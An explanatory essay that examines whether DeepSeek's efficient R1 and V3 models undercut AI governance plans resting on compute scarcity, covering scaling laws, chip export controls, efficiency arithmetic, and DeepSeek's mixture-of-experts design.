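# DeepSeek and the assumption that only a few Western actors can build frontier AI

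## The assumption about compute, and why DeepSeek put it in question

In January 2025 the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and let anyone download it. R1 roughly matched o1, which the American company OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, and R1's base model reportedly took a fraction of the computing power used to train comparable American systems. The release set off an argument about researchers' and policy specialists' plans for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and for the superintelligence that might follow.

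The day after the release, Jesse Hoogland argued on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, that many safety and governance proposals implicitly assume that the need for computing power will confine AGI to a few actors. Hoogland conceded that training still took industrial quantities of computing power, but expected future capable models to be small enough for ordinary hardware and governments to lose the ability to regulate AI by restricting chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, went further, writing in the headline of *Import AI 397* (2025) that DeepSeek meant proliferation was "guaranteed".

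### Compute, chips and scaling laws

A language model consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine which word it produces next. Training adjusts these numbers over a huge body of text until the model predicts the text well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP.

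Developers spend this much because of an empirical regularity. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* for short, gives the basic scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. The pattern holds over many orders of magnitude of compute, data and model size, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), though nobody has shown that it must go on holding. What matters here is that α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. Each further step costs a multiple of the last budget, which is why people came to think of the frontier as the property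 of whoever could pay for the next multiple.

However, loss does not fully measure how useful a model is. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A scaling law therefore supports the assumption about compute less directly than it may seem to.

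The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. Analysts often measure computing capacity in terms of one Nvidia chip, the H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. A large training run might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep an edge over it (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). These export controls also cover chip-making tools, but for a long time a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule meant to close this gap in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on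 19 November 2026 and requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

### Three camps and four claims

Three groups with different goals for AI all had reason to care where the chips were. Halt advocates want to stop frontier development, usually through an international agreement, which is easier to verify if inspectors have only a few large data centres to watch. Race advocates want democracies to reach the most powerful AI before China does, so they see China's shortage of chips as an advantage. Diffusion advocates want capability spread widely, often through open weights (the publication of a model's trained parameters), and tend to see its concentration as the danger.

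People can move between the camps. *DeepSeek don't panic*, a commentary written in the weeks after R1's release, describes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a call for America to race towards AGI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that by 2026 Amodei was calling for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI development.

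The compute-concentration premise is that frontier capability requires resources that only a few Western actors hold. Hoogland described it as one assumption, but it contains four claims, and any of them can fail while the other three hold.

The scale claim is that new frontier capabilities require very large amounts of compute. If a rich American company found a way to reach new capabilities with a thousandth of the usual compute and kept the method secret, this claim would be false. But a few American firms would still own the big clusters of chips, and outsiders would still be behind because they wouldn't know the method.

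The scarcity claim is that only a few actors can assemble that much compute. Cheaper chips could make this false by letting fifty firms in America, Europe and Japan each build a frontier-size cluster. Training a frontier model would still take as much compute, and everyone without a cluster would be as far behind as before, but a treaty or regulator would have to cover fifty firms.

The location claim adds that those actors are in the United States and allied countries, and that policy can keep it that way. A Chinese company that reached the frontier using Chinese-made chips would refute this claim, even if the number of actors at the frontier remained small.

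The remaining claim, about the lead, is that actors without such compute stay behind long enough for a plan to work. A thief who copied a model's parameters from an American data centre would eliminate the lead immediately, without owning a training cluster. An American company could legally publish its own model's parameters, which would have the same effect.

Different plans depend on these claims to different degrees. A halt depends more on there being few frontier developers than on where they are, since a treaty can include China if the number of parties is small. A race strategy can work with a dozen American competitors, but it has little basis if frontier developers are no longer all Western and the West also loses its lead.

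### Why a shared premise matters

When people who want to stop AI and people who want to win the race to build it both see chips as the point of control, their agreement is a sign that they are right only if they reached that view independently. If both relied on the same scaling papers and the same facts about chip supply, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

The plans can therefore fail together. Suppose five plans each have a 20 per cent chance of resting on a false premise about compute. The chance that all five rest on a false premise is about 1 in 3,000 if the premises are independent, but 1 in 5 if the plans all share one premise. A government or donor that backs all five to guard against being wrong is much less protected than it seems.

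The closest contemporary evidence on how many plans were in this position is *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay from January 2025. It lists seven recent developments, including DeepSeek, and concludes that together they had made many existing governance strategies obsolete. It casts doubt on any strategy that relies on a significant American lead over China. But it makes only a "small update" on the control of compute as a policy tool, and notes that DeepSeek had itself named compute as a constraint. The essay therefore supports a narrower charge than Hoogland's, that the damage was mainly to the claim of an American lead.

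The assumption about compute is still being questioned. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public, assuming that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. No outsider knows that figure well, but he guessed that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still need about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods.

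### The access effect and the performance effect

Almost every interpretation of DeepSeek depends on what happens when training gets more efficient. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) analyzed this question for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) extended the analysis to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

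In their model, money buys computing operations, and it buys more of them as hardware gets cheaper. Those operations produce performance, and they produce more of it as algorithms become more efficient. Performance is therefore a function of investment, p = f(i), and f rises over time. This rise has two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance costs less than it did, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance than it did.

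Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can reach "Capability X" at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the others lack. The cost of reaching a given capability can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

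This is why the same event could seem to confirm opposite views. The access effect let a Chinese laboratory do what only a few American ones could do months before, while the performance effect leads people to expect those American companies to use the same methods on far more chips. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* therefore concluded that DeepSeek's advances had made compute more important. Both effects are real, and the dispute is about which one matters for a given plan. A halt depends mostly on access, because Pilz and colleagues observe that a pause is likely to work only while few actors have the capability in question, and the access effect keeps increasing their number.

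Suppose efficiency rises fourfold a year. To match the leader's current model, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait until methods are ten times as efficient, which takes log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. By then, the leader can use the same methods and its original compute budget to train a model that would previously have needed ten times as much compute, so the follower is as far behind the frontier as before.

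Fourfold is near the middle of a wide range of estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given result in pretraining, the first stage of training, halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) put overall progress nearer 4.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also counts later stages of training, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

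| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end, Epoch AI) | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.7× (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 28 months | 56 months |
| 4× (the example above) | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10× (best guess, Epoch AI) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 50× (high end, Epoch AI) | 7 months | 14 months |

A plan that needs a two-year lead has time to spare if one of the top rows is right, but cannot work if the bottom row is right. The evidence does not settle which row is right.

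The calculation also omits several factors, some of which would strengthen the effect and some of which would weaken it. It assumes that the follower learns new methods as soon as the leader does, but leading developers now publish little. It holds budgets constant, but the largest investors have raised theirs fastest. Some methods also help more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves about 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found this pattern in experiments. At 10^16 FLOP, progress over a decade may have been only 20-fold, compared with a common estimate of 22,000-fold. If the pattern holds at today's scales, which are far larger than those in the experiments, the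 access effect is weak for individuals and universities but stronger for a company already training near the frontier, as DeepSeek was.

However, a follower can shorten the wait by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If the leader's weights are released or stolen, followers don't have to wait at all. A ceiling on useful performance would also help followers catch up, because the leader could not usefully improve beyond it.

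### What would count as failure

The scale claim is wrong if someone reaches a capability that no earlier model had, using a tenth or less of the compute in the largest training runs of the day. Matching an older model with less compute does not refute the claim. The access effect predicts such matches, and anyone who accepted the scale claim in 2023 should have expected them.

Scarcity depends on how many organisations could buy or rent enough chips for a frontier run. The assumption of scarcity fails if there are more than about twenty. That threshold is a judgement, but a regulator would probably struggle to keep track of many more, or to include them all in one negotiation. Ownership of the world's chips is a poor guide on its own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025,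 and that the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the operating stock. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example are about a seven-hundredth of the 20 million. Organisations beyond those five could therefore gather enough chips for a single run, though a developer also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

The location claim fails if an organisation outside the United States and its allies assembles frontier-scale compute despite export controls, through domestic chips, smuggling or rental abroad. A good Chinese model that took little compute is not evidence for or against the claim. R1 therefore provided almost no evidence about it, although commentators at the time often used the model to judge whether export controls were working.

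The lead claim has no single threshold, because plans need different amounts of time. Lag is the number of months by which a model trails the first frontier model of equal capability. The claim fails for a given plan when the lag stays shorter than the time the plan needs over several releases. *The Game Board has been Flipped* says that China was commonly thought to be about two years behind before DeepSeek, and puts the gap afterwards at 3 to 12 months. Outsiders can measure lag only against public models. When American companies hold back stronger ones, the true lag is longer than the measured one, and a plan may have more time than it appears to.

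## What transition plans assumed about compute, 2023 to 2024

Hoogland charged that many plans tacitly relied on the need for compute. But in most of the leading plans of 2023 and 2024, the writers discussed compute openly, and some argued at length that it was the right thing to control. They all wrote before late December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the base model behind R1. They disagreed about whether China could get enough chips and how long an advantage in chips would last as algorithms improved.

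### The case for governing compute

A government that wants to influence AI can try to control any of its main inputs: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest argument for choosing compute. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other research institutes.

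The transition plans began with evidence that compute matters. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the compute a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Together those rates imply that spending per training run roughly tripled each year, and developers were unlikely to keep paying for extra compute unless it improved their models. Compute also affected who could follow the leaders. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

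The rest of the argument is that chips are easier to govern than ideas. Large clusters are detectable. Amazon's cloud division had announced one with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Finally, chips are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up their speed.

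Finally, very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces the large majority of them, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use for AI.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties and algorithms no higher than medium on any. They conceded that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is computing.

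Better algorithms weaken some of these properties more than others. If training became ten times as efficient, 2,000 H100s could do the work of Amazon's 20,000. They would draw about 2.5 megawatts, and an inspector would have trouble picking them out among ordinary data centres. Exclusion would get harder too, because a smuggler would need to move only a tenth as many chips. The supply chain would stay just as concentrated. Sastry and colleagues anticipated much of this. They listed algorithmic and hardware progress among the limits on feasibility, and noted that an unforeseen improvement needing little compute could drastically change what a system can do.

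By 2024, compute thresholds had entered policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a modest use of thresholds, in which crossing one triggers notification and further tests, whose results help determine the appropriate precautions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a high threshold spares small companies and academics, who cannot afford such large runs, but it also identifies algorithmic innovation as a weakness of thresholds.

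Errors are tolerable in a filter of this kind because a dangerous small model that it misses may still be detected in other ways. They matter more when the threshold determines what is legal. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a research programme at the University of Cambridge, envisages criminal liability for training very high-risk models without a licence. It also has the national regulator revise the thresholds regularly, so its designers evidently did not expect any fixed number to last.

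### Plans to win the race

The best-known plan for racing is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, published in June of that year. He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and wanted a coalition of democracies to reach it about two years ahead of China. He thought nobody would dare to slow down for safety with a lead of only two months, but that two years would give the leader time to spend six months on extra checks at a critical point. The leader could then offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules.

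In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that frontier AI would require enormous amounts of compute, and he expected training clusters to cost $100 billion and later a trillion dollars. However, he rejected the assumption that only Western actors could build it. In the chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he called it complacent to think that export controls had taken China out of the contest.

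Aschenbrenner's argument was mostly about cost. China seemed able to make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's A100, which preceded the H100. One such chip, Huawei's Ascend 910B, cost about $17,000 and was perhaps two to three times worse than Nvidia's chips in performance per dollar. But by Aschenbrenner's figures, making a GPU, including its memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20 per cent of Nvidia's price, and GPUs account for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so manufacturing is at most 12 per cent of the total. If manufacturing cost three times as much, the data centre would be up to 24 per cent more expensive. If it cost ten times as much, the total could roughly double, which a determined government could still afford.

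Aschenbrenner thought that electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. The weak point in the argument is chip quantity. He called it a critical open question how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and a cost estimate is of little use if a factory cannot produce enough chips at any price.

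Aschenbrenner argued that better algorithms kept America ahead, and he attributed at least half of AI progress to them. Dubach (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Growth in training compute adds half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2) and algorithmic efficiency adds another half, so together they multiply "effective compute" by ten each year. Discrete improvements, such as training a model to reason in steps, add to this.

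Aschenbrenner guessed that within a few years the Western lead in algorithms might be worth having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. A tenfold advantage equals one year of progress at the combined rate for compute and algorithms, or two years if the follower's compute stops growing. His lower guess therefore gives at most the two-year lead he wanted, and perhaps only one year.

He also believed that America was about to lose this lead through poor security at its laboratories. China could steal the main algorithmic ideas, many of which a person could explain in a one-hour call. It might even steal a finished model's parameters, and then it would not need to train its own. He wanted the laboratories locked down before they leaked the key breakthroughs, which he expected within 12 to 24 months.

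Half a year before V3, Aschenbrenner, a leading advocate of the race, denied that the chip controls would be enough. But he was wrong about how China would catch up. He imagined a huge state effort that would outbuild the United States and steal its methods. He thought Chinese models at the time were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories and often copies of American open releases. His example was Yi-34B, which used essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. He did not discuss the possibility that a Chinese company with a modest cluster would develop efficient methods of its own.

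Dario Amodei relied on chips much more directly. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do, but it includes an "entente strategy", in which democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing their supply chain. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars*, which attacks the strategy. Amodei's essay also recommends scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. The strategy turns the location claim into a policy, in which the coalition is ahead because it controls the supply chain and stays ahead by denying others access.

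The passage does not mention algorithms or name China, although Tegmark reports that some people privately called the strategy "crush China". Amodei also did not say how long a temporary advantage would have to last, which makes his version of the lead claim hard to test.

The US government had been acting on similar reasoning since October 2022, when it introduced its main chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, describes a monopoly over the mass production of advanced AI chips as the crux of American strategy. The most ambitious version of that strategy was the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule issued on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. It left 18 countries free to buy AI chips, put conditions and caps on most others, and continued the effective ban on sales to China. It also required large American cloud companies to keep at least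 half of their capacity in the United States.

### Plans to halt development

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for some twenty years, responded in *Time* to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of war.

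Yudkowsky's plan to cap compute depends on superintelligence requiring large training runs, since a cap accomplishes nothing if small runs are enough. It also depends on clusters being scarce, because enforcers have to find every one. It does not depend on an American lead. Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and he would have allowed no exceptions for any government.

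Location still matters for enforcement, though. In a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. China has nuclear weapons, so a cluster there would be a very different target, and in practice the plan requires China's consent.

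Yudkowsky expected algorithms to improve and said the cap should fall over the years to compensate, but he gave no rate. If efficiency rises fourfold a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within about three years and four months to hold capability constant. A 100-day run at the cap would then need about 290 H100s instead of 29,000. Enforcement would get harder each year as the cap fell, because far more organisations can get hold of 290 chips and an inspector is far less likely to notice them.

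The same problem is worse for a plan with a longer horizon. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first create their own regulators and laws, including licences for models above a certain size, and then international institutions strong enough to survive geopolitical rivalry. After that, researchers would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

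If efficiency only doubled each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would improve about a millionfold over 20 years. A single H100 could then do in three days what once took 10^26 FLOP. At fourfold a year, the gain would be a trillionfold, and no limit on compute could keep up.

Progress would almost certainly be slower under a ban. Sastry and colleagues note that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to test algorithmic ideas, so a limit on compute also slows the search for better methods. *A Narrow Path* would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems. Its authors told readers in a discussion that this covers systems "found" through mathematical optimisation, but not code that people write. It could therefore block automated AI research without stopping people from inventing better algorithms. One reader, who had written a rival plan, considered this the main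 weakness, because monitoring large data centres does not easily stop algorithmic progress.

A stricter rule on hardware would gain some time. In a separate brief, ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, proposes requiring a licence for data centres and cloud providers that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre just under the limit would need almost eight years for a run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, but only nine and a half months for a run of 10^24. An unlicensed data centre could therefore train a model like GPT-4 in nine and a half months once methods became ten times as efficient, which would take about three years if efficiency doubled annually, or one year at Epoch AI's best guess.

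### Plans to spread capability

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, partly as a reply to "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin agreed that technology is usually good but thought AI might be an exception. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, as an alternative to protecting people through government control of AI. Society would instead speed up the technologies that help people defend themselves. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that the essay combines ideas that people often think are in tension, such as slowing down and going faster.

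D/acc's concern about concentrated power makes most sense if the scale and scarcity claims are at least partly true. If anyone could build frontier AI cheaply, a monopoly would be unlikely, and the main problem would be the number of potential attackers. But d/acc does not depend on where the chips are or on China being behind.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, how better algorithms could concentrate power, although many people expect them to spread it. If every AI system grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases.

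A simple equation shows the difference. When a system's capability x grows at a rate kx, growth is exponential, and a leader who starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. When it grows at a rate kx², the solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

With k = 0.1 and starting levels of 1.1 and 1.0, the leader reaches 110 after nine years and the follower reaches 10, so a 10 per cent advantage becomes an elevenfold one. Buterin's worst case was a sudden jump, such as an algorithmic discovery or a hundredfold increase in compute, that would let whoever achieved it first find all the later improvements before anyone else. This is an extreme form of the performance effect. Whether it is realistic depends on how quickly discoveries leak, and Aschenbrenner thought they would leak almost immediately.

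In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made that year's most prominent case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it together with Llama 3.1, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and more than 16,000 H100 GPUs to train the largest model, so frontier models with open weights depended on one very rich company.

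Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive and China is good at espionage. He said closing them would mainly hurt start-ups and universities. He also thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater compute to keep criminals and other bad actors in check.

His argument therefore depends on compute staying scarce, even though its purpose is to spread capability. Efficiency gains weaken it less than they weaken a cap, because better methods help attackers and defenders alike and leave the ratio of their compute unchanged. However, that ratio doesn't protect defenders if an attacker only needs to reach some fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a dangerous pathogen.

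### Which claims the camps shared

| Plan or argument | Claims it needs | Algorithmic progress | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | Scale, scarcity | Thresholds must change as methods improve | Controls might speed up Chinese chip-making |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 (race) | Scale, lead | At least half of all progress; theft could erase the lead | Could outbuild the United States |
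| Amodei, October 2024 (race) | All four | Absent from the strategy passage | Not named; adversaries must not get chips |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 (halt) | Scale, scarcity | The cap moves down to compensate | Must see that the US seeks no advantage |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 (halt) | Scale, scarcity | Bans AI that improves other AI | International institutions must withstand rivalry |
| Buterin, November 2023 (diffusion) | Scale, scarcity (as sources of danger) | A sudden leap could let one actor take over | Plan does not depend on China's position |
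| Zuckerberg, July 2024 (diffusion) | Scale, scarcity | Open release keeps everyone on similar models | Would steal closed models anyway |

All three camps relied openly on the scale claim, but much of their agreement goes back to the same research. Sastry and colleagues rest their case partly on a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which Amodei co-wrote. Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI.

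The assumption that only a few actors could build frontier AI was nearly as widespread, but fewer people defended it, so Hoogland's word "implicitly" fits it best. Sastry and colleagues wrote that only "tens of organizations" were developing AI at the frontier, and took this as a sign that compute was governable. But that may already be more than the twenty or so organizations a regulator could follow.

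Part of the race camp made the location claim. Amodei and the US government openly presented it as a goal for policy, while Aschenbrenner argued against it. The race camp also made the lead claim in its usual form, an American lead over China, and Aschenbrenner was unusual in putting a number on that lead. Halt advocates needed time too, but they needed the ban to last until researchers had learned to control AI, regardless of who was ahead when the ban began.

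### Warnings about algorithms before DeepSeek

Many of these authors discussed algorithmic progress, so it is hard to argue that all three camps overlooked it. The most direct criticism came from Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Her paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024) called existing compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly.

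Hooker pointed out that small models often outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers could also improve a model with little extra training compute, for example by using better data or giving it more compute when it answers. If regulators insisted on compute thresholds, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed.

Two months later, OpenAI introduced o1, which seemed to confirm one of these points. According to Rhodium Group, the model performed better when it had more time, and therefore more compute, to think before answering. A regulator who looked only at training FLOP would have missed that gain.

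However, Hooker's critique was narrower than a challenge to the compute-concentration premise. A small model that beats an old large one is an example of the access effect and does not refute the scale claim. Her critique seriously weakens the case for a law that treats everything under 10^25 FLOP as safe, and for a halt that relies on a compute cap. It weakens Amodei's strategy much less, since that strategy needed only a temporary advantage at the frontier.

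Yudkowsky and Sastry et al. both warned that limits on compute would have to change, but neither worked out how soon those limits would reach clusters too small to police.

The other gap concerns who would make the discoveries. Aschenbrenner took algorithms more seriously than any other author in the table, but he expected Western laboratories to make the important discoveries and thought China might steal them. His main remedy was therefore better security at those laboratories, which would not stop a Chinese laboratory from developing its own methods.

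## How DeepSeek trained its models, and what the published cost covered, May 2024 to January 2025

DeepSeek developed efficient training methods and published them. Between May 2024 and January 2025 it released three models. V2 introduced most of the design, V3 enlarged it, and R1 added step-by-step reasoning. Its papers give enough detail for an outsider to check most of the compute figures, but not to work out the company's total spending.

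### The company and its first cluster

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computer models to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. High-Flyer funded the company, so it had no outside investors pressing for a product.

DeepSeek also had chips from the start. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s dating from 2021. The A100 was then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the United States restricted it in 2022. The engineers had planned the cluster for the deep learning of the time, such as image recognition, where popular models had under a billion parameters. They therefore bought the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server, not Nvidia's own DGX machines, in which fast links join all eight chips. Each chip ran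 about 83 per cent as fast as it would have in a DGX, but a server cost only 60 per cent as much. The network needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 in the standard design. An and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster cost about half as much as Nvidia's equivalent.

In exchange, the engineers had to write their own software to make up for the slow links between chips. They faced the same problem with V3, this time because of American export rules.

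### Fewer operations for each token

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and a dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, as a rule of thumb, so this model needed about 2.4 trillion operations per token.

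DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models use a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward network into many small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion for each token. V3, released that December, had 671 billion and used 37 billion.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers. Each layer after the first three contains 257 experts, one of which processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and selects the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the outputs, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

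Each expert has about 44 million parameters, in three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048. The 58 layers with 257 experts each hold about 656 billion parameters, or 98 per cent of the model. Each token uses only nine experts per layer, or 23 billion parameters in total. Attention and the remaining parts make up the rest of the 37 billion parameters used for each token.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, count the operations more exactly, including those for attention. Training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 155 billion for V2, 394 billion for a dense Chinese model with 72 billion parameters, and 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. V3 was nearly three times the size of V2 but needed only 1.6 times as many operations per token.

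A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic needed for each token but not the memory, because any expert might be needed for the next one. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can hold. Zhao and colleagues say that a $10,000 server with a consumer graphics card can still run the whole model at nearly 20 tokens a second for a single user. DeepSeek's own service, which has to answer many people at once, generates text on units of 320 GPUs.

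### Keeping the experts busy

If the router happens to send most tokens to a few experts early in training, those experts improve and receive still more, while the other experts and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually counter this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that they add to the prediction error. But the penalty sometimes causes the router to send a token to a worse expert, which makes the model's predictions less accurate.

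V3 mostly does without the penalty. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score only when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose two experts score 0.62 and 0.60 for a token, and the first has been overloaded and the second underloaded for 30 steps. Their biases, starting from zero, are now −0.03 and +0.03, so the second expert ranks higher, with 0.63 against 0.59. The weight on its output still comes from the original 0.60, so the bias affects only where tokens go.

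The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* tests this on a model of 229 billion parameters trained on 578 billion tokens. Dropping the penalty raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 68.3 to 67.2. V3 itself kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, so "auxiliary-loss-free" is slightly too strong.

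Spreading experts over many chips also adds communication time, because tokens have to travel to them. This took longer on the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, which Nvidia had designed for China after the 2022 controls. Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800 resembles the H100 but has slower links between the chips in a server, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. It is also slower at very high-precision arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

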